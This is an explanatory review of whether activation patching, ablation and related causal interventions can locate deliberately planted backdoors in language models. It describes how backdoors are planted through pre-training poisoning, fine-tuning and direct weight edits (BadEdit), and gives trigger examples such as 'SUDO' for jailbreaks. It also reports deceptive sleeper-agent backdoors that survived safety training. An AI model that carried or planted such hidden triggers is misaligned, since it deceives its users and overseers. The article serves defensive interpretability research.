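# Can causal interventions reliably locate deliberately planted backdoors in neural networks?

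## What is a planted backdoor, and what counts as locating it?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Without the trigger the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor attack to 2017. In that attack, BadNets, researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

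Researchers can try to locate a backdoor in a network using causal interventions, which overwrite or remove parts of the network's internal activity to see how the output changes. Before asking how reliable these interventions are, it helps to define what a backdoor looks like in practice, what the "parts" are, and what counts as finding the right ones.

### A harmless example

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English language models with a deliberately planted backdoor. When an English text ends with the trigger, the three-word Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue in French. To plant this behaviour, the team scattered 25,600 poisoned samples through the training data, each an English text that switched to French right after the phrase. The models trained on each sample once, among trillions of tokens (the words and word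 fragments into which a language model divides text).

The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the planted output. Godey and colleagues measured it on 1,000 English texts that postdate the training data. The trigger phrase produced French 91.2% of the time in the smallest, 1.5-billion-parameter model, 98.9% in the 8-billion model and 99.3% in the 24-billion one.

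A high ASR alone does not show that a model has a backdoor, since a model that always wrote French would score 100%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two more measures for a similar language switch. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger on which the model stays in its original language. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a phrase that resembles the trigger but should have no effect. These lookalike inputs are especially useful as control inputs, which match the triggered input but lack a working trigger. For the French switch, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten fake Latin phrases, each with the same number of tokens as the real trigger, both in total and in each word.

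Triggers and behaviours can be much less simple than this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the backdoors that a US intelligence research programme built to test its contractors. One type of trigger was a colour filter over a whole photograph. Another was a patch that worked only on images of one class. In one language model, the planted behaviour was to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a fictional product. The model wrote new advertisements to suit the question rather than only repeating those in its training data.

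### How backdoors get in

The French switch came in through pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from text, most of it from the web. Anyone who can put text on the web could in principle add to that text. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. In their experiments, 250 documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

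A backdoor can also be planted during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task or turns it into an assistant. The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with deceptive backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived standard safety training, and training against known bad behaviour sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. If more training can't reliably remove a backdoor, that is a reason to look for the parts of the model that produce it.

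An attacker with access to the finished model can also skip training and change the weights directly. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with 15 example sentences, which took two minutes of computing for GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method treats certain weight matrices as a lookup table, in which an input vector (the key) retrieves an output vector (the value). They insert a trigger, a nonsense word such as "tq", into the example sentences and record the keys that arise at its position. They then search for values that make the target output, such as the label "negative" for a film review, as likely as possible. Finally, they solve for a change in the weights that links the new keys to the new values and disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible. The edited model labelled every review containing the trigger negative. *Security in the Fine-Tuning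 Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests of the method have used classification, fact editing and the sentiment of replies. It is therefore unclear how well the method would plant a more complex behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this research are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them in a way that suits work on interventions, and only a little of that description is needed here.

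A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each token position (the token's place in the text) passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. An attention head gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, weighting some more heavily than others, and adds the result to the current position. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, called a "feedforward network" in the primer, then processes each position separately through a large set of units called neurons. Attention heads are therefore the only parts that move information between positions. BadEdit's lookup table is in the MLP blocks.

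After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix, W, to get the logits, a score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because every part works by addition, and leaving aside some rescaling, the scores split into separate contributions:

logits = (input vector + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs) × W

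In the French example, the trigger has to raise the scores of French words at the position where the continuation begins. With this equation, a researcher can calculate how much each head or MLP block directly contributes to that increase. However, a head in an early layer might only detect that the three Latin words have occurred together. Its direct contribution could be close to zero, yet the switch to French could depend on it entirely, because later parts take its output as their input. This is one reason researchers intervene on the parts instead of only calculating their direct contributions.

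A component is anything on which a researcher can intervene, such as a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a layer's whole output at one token position. Some of these locate a backdoor much more precisely than others. The residual stream at one position holds everything that earlier layers have added there, so replacing all of it can show that the trigger's effect passes through that point, but not which head or MLP block put it there.

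### What the experimenter knows, and what training decides

If an interpretability tool (a method for explaining what goes on inside a network) suggests that a classifier confuses two things because of some background detail, there is often no independent way to check. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, proposed planted backdoors as a remedy, because whoever plants a backdoor already knows its trigger. They planted 12 in an image classifier, with triggers such as a smiley-face patch or the presence of a fork, and tested whether various tools could help people identify the triggers.

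*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes further advantages of the French switch. The experimenter knows the trigger, a program can identify the output language, and nobody has to build a model that does something dangerous.

Success on such a test is still limited evidence that a tool is useful. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted associations particularly strongly, which may make them easier to find than accidental faults, and they warn against treating the test as sufficient on its own. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which reports on a follow-up contest, calls the test "a basic sanity check". Failing it seems to count heavily against a method, more than passing it counts in the method's favour.

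A more serious problem for locating a backdoor is that planting it doesn't reveal which components implement it. The experimenter picks the trigger, the behaviour and the poisoned samples, but training then adjusts billions of weights until the behaviour appears, and the usual procedure doesn't specify which heads or MLP blocks will be involved. Godey and colleagues knew exactly what their Latin phrase would do, but not which parts of the model would produce that behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues had to look for the mechanism by experiment, just as they would have in a model that someone else had poisoned.

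Researchers can't infer a backdoor's location from its behaviour either. Li and colleagues normally edited layers 15 to 17 of GPT2-XL, but they got an attack success rate close to 100% almost anywhere between layers 15 and 35. Two models could therefore respond to "tq" in the same way with the edit in quite different layers. Researchers also can't assume that what they learn about one backdoor's location applies to another. Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, caution that single-token triggers, harmful behaviours or backdoors from fine-tuning may work through different mechanisms from the French switch.

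Some methods are partial exceptions because they give the person planting the backdoor some control over its location. An attacker who edits the weights directly knows which ones changed. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a training method that adds a term to the objective to make selected attention heads concentrate on the trigger.

Even these don't give a full list of the components responsible for the backdoor. In BadEdit, the edited MLP blocks respond at the position of the trigger. If other words follow the trigger, only attention heads can carry the effect forward to the position where the model gives its answer. The edit leaves those heads unchanged, but the backdoor can't work without them. If only the edited layers count as correct, a researcher who identifies one of these heads would be marked wrong. In a proper known-answer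 test, the experimenter fixes the responsible components beforehand, and must also decide then whether components like these heads count as correct answers.

### Five meanings of "locating a backdoor"

Researchers use "locating", "finding" and "detecting" for several tasks, and a method can do well at one and be useless for another.

1. Telling that a model has a backdoor. The answer is a yes or no about the whole model.
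2. Recovering the trigger. The answer is an input, such as a phrase or an image patch.
3. Finding components that affect the backdoor. The answer is one or more parts of the network whose alteration changes the planted behaviour.
4. Finding all the components that affect it. The answer is a complete list.
5. Finding a place where someone can remove it safely. The answer is a change to the model that stops the planted behaviour and leaves its other abilities intact.

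Trojan-detection competitions mostly ask entrants to flag backdoored models or recover triggers, and neither task requires knowing which components implement the backdoor. Some of the detectors that Reese and colleagues describe look for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. An investigator who recovers the trigger knows about as much as the builders of the French switch did when they finished training.

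Finding components that affect the backdoor is too easy without some restriction. Wiping out the entire residual stream at the last position will stop the model from switching to French, because the model will no longer produce sensible text. The result is informative only when the effect is specific to the planted behaviour, and judging that requires suitable control inputs and a component small enough to be worth identifying.

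The claim that a list is complete is much stronger. To support it, an experimenter has to show that the components left off the list don't matter, either individually or in combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, and a model with 1,000 attention heads already has 499,500 pairs of heads. How much completeness matters depends on the purpose. Someone studying how the French switch works can learn a good deal from a single head that takes part in it, but an auditor who has to vouch for the model needs to know that no second route remains.

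Locating a backdoor is different from removing it safely. Antoun and colleagues write that detecting a backdoor and editing it "are different tasks relying on different components". Suppose the Latin phrase works through heads that the model also needs for ordinary French. An experiment that identified those heads would be correct, but deleting them would damage the model's French. Lasnier and colleagues raise this risk about their own results. Developers can also weaken a backdoor without knowing where it is, for instance by retraining or fine-tuning the whole model, both of which NIST lists among the standard remedies. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

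To locate a planted backdoor reliably, causal interventions mainly need to find all the components that affect the backdoor's behaviour. Intervening on a component directly tests whether it affects the output. It is harder to tell whether a series of such tests has found every relevant component, and this depends a good deal on what the experimenter replaces each component with.

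## How do patching and ablation decide that a component is responsible?

Activation patching replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) on one input with its activation on another. Ablation removes the component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. In both cases, the researcher then checks whether the model's output changes. The result needs careful interpretation because a component can be enough to produce a behaviour without being needed for it, or the reverse.

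### One patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the model. For the French switch and a single attention head, they would go like this:

1. Triggered run: the model reads an English text that ends with the Latin trigger, and the researcher saves every component's activations.
2. Control run: the model reads the same text with a fake Latin phrase in place of the trigger, and the researcher records the output.
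3. Patched run: the model reads the control text again, but the researcher overwrites the chosen head's output with the one saved from the triggered run. All later parts of the model do their usual computation on the altered residual stream.

The researcher also needs a number for how far the output leans towards French. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of a French word such as "Le" minus the logit of "The", at the position where the continuation begins. Suppose it is 6 in the triggered run, −2 in the control run and 4 in the patched run. Recovery is the share of the gap between the control and triggered runs that the patch restores:

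recovery = (patched − control) / (triggered − control) = (4 − (−2)) / (6 − (−2)) = 6/8 = 75%

A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it restored the full effect of the trigger. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards English. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 6 makes "Le" about 400 times as likely as "The", and a difference of 4 makes it about 55 times as likely. The patched model in this example therefore strongly prefers French, even though the recovery is only 75%.

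The researcher then repeats the patched run for every head and MLP block, usually over many pairs of texts, and looks for the components with the highest average recovery.

### Sufficient and necessary components

The experiment above copies triggered activations into a control run. High recovery means the head's activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour when everything else starts as it was in the control run. The opposite experiment copies control activations into a triggered run. If the French disappears, the head's original activation was necessary. The effect is then the share of the gap that the patch removes, (triggered − patched) / (triggered − control).

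Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the sufficiency test "denoising" and the necessity test "noising", and stress that the two aren't symmetric. They illustrate this with a made-up model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". If the control input consists of random words, necessity tests identify both the head and the neuron, because the completion fails if either is disrupted. Sufficiency tests identify only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't restore the missing word "Peace".

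Restoring the neuron works because its saved activation already reflects both words and everything the head did with them. Similarly, a late component with high recovery may only pass along the trigger's effect. Someone using only sufficiency tests to find the French switch could find the part that makes French words more likely and miss the part that detects the Latin phrase.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

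A necessity test doesn't strictly need a matched control text, because the researcher can put other values in place of the component's activation.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) objects that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so removing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the behaviour under study. For example, if a neuron's activation is always close to 10, setting it to zero gives later components a value they never received in training.

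Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so the result depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. If every reference text contained the Latin trigger, the average would still carry the trigger's signal and the backdoor might keep working. The average may also be a value the component never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half the texts and at 10 on the others has a mean of 5.

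Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input. If that input is a matched control, this is the same as the necessity test by patching. The component produces the new activation on that other input, but the new activation and the other components' activations might not occur together on any single text. With a matched control, for example, one head's output reflects the fake phrase while its neighbours' outputs reflect the real one.

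Zhang and Nanda studied how much unnatural states matter, using a task from Wang and colleagues. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and they normally give it 0.58 of their attention on average. Zhang and Nanda made control inputs either by swapping one name for the other or by adding random noise to the model's representation of the name. After a swap, the heads attended just as selectively, but to the other name. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

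This affected how important other components looked. When Zhang and Nanda restored a group of earlier heads that steer the name-copying heads, the logit difference returned to 1.04 times its normal value in the swapped sentences but only 0.49 times in the noisy ones. They call their evidence tentative but recommend swapping in similar words wherever possible. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise prefer patching between matched prompts to ablation in most situations, partly because it disturbs the model less and leaves unchanged whatever the two prompts share.

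### Two components that hide each other

Even with ideal replacement values, testing one component at a time can miss components that matter. Suppose components A and B both carry the trigger's signal in the triggered run ("on") and neither does in the control run ("off"). "Remove" means replacing a component's triggered activation with its control activation, and "restore" means the reverse.

In the first example the two are redundant, and the model writes French if either A or B is on:

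| Starting run | Intervention | A | B | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | None | on | on | French | |
| Triggered | Remove A | off | on | French | None |
| Triggered | Remove B | on | off | French | None |
| Triggered | Remove both | off | off | English | Switch lost |
| Control | None | off | off | English | |
| Control | Restore A | on | off | French | Switch restored |
| Control | Restore B | off | on | French | Switch restored |

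Restoring components one at a time reveals that both A and B are involved in the backdoor, but a researcher who only removed them one at a time would conclude that neither is.

In the second example the model writes French only if A and B are both on:

| Starting run | Intervention | A | B | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | None | on | on | French | |
| Triggered | Remove A | off | on | English | Switch lost |
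| Triggered | Remove B | on | off | English | Switch lost |
| Control | None | off | off | English | |
| Control | Restore A | on | off | English | None |
| Control | Restore B | off | on | English | None |
| Control | Restore both | on | on | French | Switch restored |

Here removal reveals both components and restoration reveals neither.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and adds a third, the ADDER gate, in which each component contributes its own share. If the logit difference is −2 without either component, and A adds 5 and B adds 3, restoring A alone gives a recovery of 5/8 and restoring B alone gives 3/8. Removing either component causes a loss equal to its recovery, so both tests reveal both components.

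According to Chen and colleagues, most automated searches work by removal and so tend to miss some of the components in a redundant arrangement. They propose searching by both removal and restoration, then comparing the results. Components found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both are additive. For simplicity, their analysis assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output.

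### Why single tests aren't enough

Without that assumption, running both tests on single components can still fail. For example, a backdoor might have two separate routes, so that the model writes French if A and B are both on or if C and D are both on. Removing any one component has no effect, because the other route still works. Restoring any one has no effect either, because the other component in its route is still off. The eight tests would therefore miss all four components.

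Testing components in pairs solves this case. Restoring A and B together brings the French back, and so does restoring C and D. Removing one component from each route stops the French, but removing A and B together does not, so the researcher has to try the right pairs. A backdoor with three routes would require removing at least three components at once.

Some searches avoid this problem by permanently leaving out any component whose removal has no effect, then testing the others. In this example, the search would discard A and B and then find that C and D are necessary. The resulting list is correct but incomplete, since C and D can produce the French by themselves. Anyone who relied on it to disable the backdoor would leave the route through A and B intact.

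Redundancy also occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Their final account of the task involved 26 heads. They would count it as complete if removing any subset of the 26 affected the listed heads on their own and the whole model in the same way. There are about 67 million subsets, so they had to sample. Random subsets and whole families of heads gave reassuring results, but a search for bad cases found subsets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A claim that a list of backdoor components is complete is therefore more credible if the researchers searched hard for counterexamples.

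Group tests can also reveal effects that are small or invisible when components are tested one at a time. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together on a factual-recall task. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. They suggest that the layers may jointly do something that no single layer can. However, a group test doesn't show which layers in the group matter.

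When there are too many groups of components to test, random sampling can still put an upper bound on how large an effect the search could plausibly have missed. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) set aside the components with large effects, patch random subsets of the rest, and calculate this bound from the results.

### Following one path

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. If patching an early head restores the French, the head might raise the scores of French words directly, or it might act through a later head. Path patching separates these possibilities by changing the head's output only where it enters one chosen later component. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique and used it to work backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits, then heads that directly affect those heads, and so on.

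Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. They explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total as a transformer layer does:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path it can take: straight to the output, through f₀ only, through f₁ only, or through f₀ and then f₁. Numbering the four copies gives

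output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

To test the path through both layers, the researcher sets x₃ to the control input and leaves the triggered input in the other three places. If the output stays the same, that path doesn't matter. The number of paths in such a network doubles with every layer, so researchers choose a set of paths they believe are important, feed the control input to all the others, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

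This test can be hard to pass. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to induction heads in a small two-layer model. These heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The simplest account of how they work explained only 28% of their effect, and adding paths that the account had left out raised this to 49%. Similarly, an account of a backdoor in which one head detects the phrase and another switches the language could be right about both heads and still leave out most of what happens.

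### Estimating patches with gradients

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests, so testing many components takes a lot of computation. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a text of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all the patches at once. It relies on the gradient, which measures how much the logit difference would change for a tiny change in each number of an activation. For patching triggered activations into a control run, the estimate is

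estimated effect = (triggered activation − control activation) · gradient in the control run

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a head's activation is two numbers, (3, 1) in the triggered run and (1, 2) in the control run, and the gradient is (2, −1). The activation difference is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5. If the true effect were 6, as in the first example, the estimate would give a recovery of 63% instead of 75%.

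Attribution patching needs two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The total is equivalent to about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token text takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces the compute by a factor of 30,000.

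The estimate is first-order, meaning it assumes that the model's response keeps the slope it has at the starting point. It therefore fails when components are redundant. In the triggered run of the OR example, a small change to A makes no difference while B is on, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient-based removal searches miss OR gates entirely and that gradient-based restoration searches miss AND gates. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports one comparison in which the estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

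The usual advice is therefore to screen components with gradients and then patch the highest-scoring ones, as Kramár and colleagues do and as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Newer methods try to improve the gradient estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a term for the curvature of the response, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a small number of real patches to correct the other estimates. Real patches can rule out components that the screen wrongly flagged, but they won't recover a backdoor component that the screen scored near zero, because only high-scoring components are patched.

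### What the set-up decides in advance

Before running the experiment, the researcher chooses a control input, the token positions to patch and a way to measure the output, and each choice limits what the experiment can find.

Patching only traces the difference between the two inputs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, while patching between the first sentence and an Italian version of it traces how the model handles the language. With the French switch, patching with a control text that has no Latin phrase would also flag components that respond to any Latin. Using fake Latin phrases as the control screens those components out, because the components are equally active in both runs. But if the backdoor depends on a general Latin detector, the fake phrases will make that detector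 look irrelevant.

Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name-copying heads when they changed the second mention of "John" in sentences like the one above. When they changed the first mentions of the two names instead, almost every method they tried found all three. They recommend varying which words to change. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using prompts that differ narrowly to explore, and a wide range of prompts to confirm that a finished list of components is complete.

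The choice of position to patch matters because the trigger's effect moves through the text. Take a film review with the nonsense trigger "tq" near the beginning and the model's verdict at the end. Before the first layer, the triggered and control reviews differ only at "tq", so copying the entire residual stream at that position will always restore the backdoor. After the last layer, copying it at the final position will always do the same. Researchers can learn about the mechanism only from the layers in between, where the effect moves from one position to the other. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that information about the repeated name moved to the end of the sentence mostly in layers 7 and 8. A researcher who patched only the final position would miss any component that acts at the trigger.

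The same patch can score quite differently under different output measures. In the first example, the logit differences of 6, −2 and 4 gave a recovery of 75%. If "Le" and "The" were the only possible words, the probability of "Le" would be 99.8% in the triggered run, 11.9% in the control run and 98.2% in the patched run, and the recovery would be 98%. With a yes-or-no measure of whether the model prefers French, it would be 100%.

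Zhang and Nanda favour the logit difference for exploratory work, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against a behaviour. If the probability of French is already close to zero in the control run, a patch that makes French even less likely barely changes it, so the researcher would overlook a head that suppresses the backdoor. However, the logit difference can count damage to the model as recovery. A patch that scrambled the model until "Le" and "The" scored equally would bring the logit difference from −2 to 0, a recovery of 25%. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two words' scores separately to catch this.

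Attack success rate is a yes-or-no measure averaged over many texts. If ten heads each contribute a tenth of the effect, removing any one of them might leave the success rate at 99%, so none of the ten would appear responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such measures better suited to confirming a result, for example by checking whether removing all ten heads together stops the French output.

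## What have interventions found in models backdoored by fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is a convenient way to plant a backdoor for study because about a thousand examples are enough and the process can start from a trained model. Interventions on several such models have found the backdoor in different places. The evidence suggested that it was in MLP blocks in the first few layers of small models, and in a few dozen attention heads in larger ones. These findings may be compatible, since the studies differed in what they tested, at which positions, and how they scored the results.

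### Early MLP blocks in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, planted backdoors in toy models and in GPT-2 Medium. They first trained the toy models, which had three layers and 338,000 parameters, on strings of words without grammar, in which positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones. They then fine-tuned these models on data in which 3% of the strings turned negative after one particular positive word, such as "love". They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, to write abusive text after the phrase "albert and james".

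In the toy models they measured negativity, the share of negative words among the ten highest-scoring next words. After a positive word followed by the trigger, negativity was 0.35 in a model that knew only positive and negative words, and 0.23 in one that also knew neutral words. They looked for the responsible components in four ways:

1. **Mean ablation.** Replacing any one of the three MLP blocks with its average output brought negativity to zero. Replacing the first attention layer did so too, but it also made the output incoherent. The third attention layer gave mixed results: negativity fell to 0.08 in one model and rose to 0.50 in the other.
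2. **Logit lens.** This method multiplies a component's output by the final matrix W to see which words it directly favours. At the trigger, the first and third MLP blocks strongly favoured negative words, and no attention head clearly did.
3. **Activation patching.** They replaced each component's output with its average on pairs of positive words. Negativity fell from 0.23 to 0.03 or less for all six components, so the test couldn't separate them. They called the result inconclusive and suspected that the replacement disrupted the model too much.
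4. **Freezing.** They held some weights fixed during the poisoned fine-tuning. With the MLP blocks frozen, the backdoor took 50% longer to learn and was 60% weaker. It was strongest when only the first MLP block and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) could change.

Lamparth and Reuel concluded that the backdoor depends mainly on the early MLP blocks and the embeddings. The model still needs its attention layers, but these can stay as they were before the poisoning.

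They then checked this by building crude substitutes for the MLP blocks. They recorded a block's outputs, found the few directions a₁, a₂, … along which those outputs varied most, and replaced the whole block with

f(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂ · h)a₂ + …

Here h is the vector entering the block. The substitute measures how far h points along each direction and adds that much of the direction back, multiplied by a scaling factor σ. Only the scaling factors are left to adjust. In the simpler toy model, a substitute with a single direction reproduced the original negativity of 0.35. Reducing its scaling factor to 60% switched the backdoor off, and raising it to 110% increased negativity to 0.42, while the responses to other word pairs stayed the same.

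The exact match is weak evidence, because Lamparth and Reuel chose the scaling factors to reproduce the model's behaviour. A comparison with the second attention layer is more informative. They built a substitute for that layer in the same way, and changing its scaling factors moved negativity only from 0.23 to between 0.26 and 0.30. With the substitute for the first MLP block, prediction error was also high enough to lose about a third of what the toy model had gained from training.

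The evidence from GPT-2 Medium was less clear. The attack success rate, measured as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's text, was only 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Mean-ablating the MLP block in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the rate to between 0.13 and 0.19, while ablating any single attention layer from the second to the eighth left it at 0.23 or higher. Ablating the MLP blocks in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12, hardly lower than ablating the layer 3 block alone. Substitutes for those two blocks raised it back to 0.19, recovering about 40% of the drop. In a clean copy of GPT-2 Medium, similar substitutes and altered trigger embeddings produced a success rate of just 0.06.

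Ablating components after layer 8 had little effect on the finished backdoor, but freezing the MLP block in layer 22 during fine-tuning cut the success rate to 0.12, a slightly larger reduction than freezing layer 2 produced. Lamparth and Reuel point out that freezing changes what training can do, so the backdoor may form elsewhere. Freezing therefore helps show which components training tends to use, but it can't locate a backdoor that already exists. Lamparth and Reuel also caution that their results may not extend to stronger backdoors or larger models.

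### Attention drawn to the trigger

In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained backdoored and clean BERT models to label reviews as positive or negative. BERT is an older kind of transformer often used to classify text. In some attention heads, most tokens attend most strongly to the same token, such as "brilliant" or a full stop. When Lyu and colleagues inserted the trigger into a review, many of these heads in the backdoored models switched to the trigger.

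Attention heads switched to the trigger far more often in backdoored models than in clean ones. On IMDB film reviews, 86% of the backdoored models had at least one head that switched from a separator, such as a full stop, to the trigger, compared with 1% of the clean models. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) similarly reports that about 94% of 95 backdoored models had heads in which most tokens attended chiefly to the trigger, while none of 94 clean models did. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) instead identifies a backdoor by unusually similar attention patterns across several heads when the trigger is present.

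Such heads are good evidence that a model has a backdoor. To test whether they also cause the misclassification, Lyu and colleagues removed them, up to 26 of the 96 heads on average in the IMDB models. They set the attention weights to zero and blocked the part of the residual connection that runs alongside each head, a harsher intervention than usual. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 31 percentage points, but the backdoor had worked on about 97% of these reviews, so the models still got roughly two thirds of them wrong. On three other sets of reviews, the gain was between 22 and 32 points.

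The heads therefore seem to contribute to the backdoor without accounting for most of it. The gain may understate their role, because removing a quarter of a model's heads can itself cause errors. Many of the heads may also respond to the trigger without much influence on the label. Either way, attention patterns alone would not have fully explained the backdoor, even though they gave a clear signal.

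### Thirty-two heads in Llama and Qwen

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied much larger models: Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They planted three backdoors, each with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, and poisoned 10% of the examples:

- **Label change.** Lines of old verse placed around a news article made the model label sports news as world news.
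- **Fixed refusal.** The phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of an ordinary request made the model reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."
- **Jailbreak.** The word "SUDO", at a random place in a harmful request, made the model comply.

They first trained simple classifiers to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using the residual stream at the last token. These classifiers were right 90% to 100% of the time from the first layer onwards, so information about the trigger reaches the last position early, but this doesn't show which parts of the model use it.

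To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues recorded every head's output at the last token of 96 triggered prompts and averaged it. They then ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output with its triggered average, and measured how much likelier the backdoor reply became. For a clean prompt x and a backdoor reply y′ of n tokens, the causal indirect effect (CIE) of a head is

CIE = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

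The exponent 1/n turns the probability of the whole reply into a typical probability per token, so long replies don't automatically score close to zero. The CIE tests for sufficiency, and each head's final score is its average CIE over many prompts.

A head can score high without being able to produce the backdoor behavior alone. One head near the end of Llama's 32 layers raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 0.2, one of the clearest effects in the study. If the per-token probability of a ten-token reply rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of the whole reply would rise from one in ten billion to about six in a million, so the model would still almost never write it.

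Yu and colleagues next tested necessity. They ran triggered prompts, set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, and recorded the attack success rate (in %):

| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Label change | 100 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
| Llama | Fixed refusal | 100 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 75.78 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
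| Qwen | Label change | 91.94 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
| Qwen | Fixed refusal | 100 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
| Qwen | Jailbreak | 78.91 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

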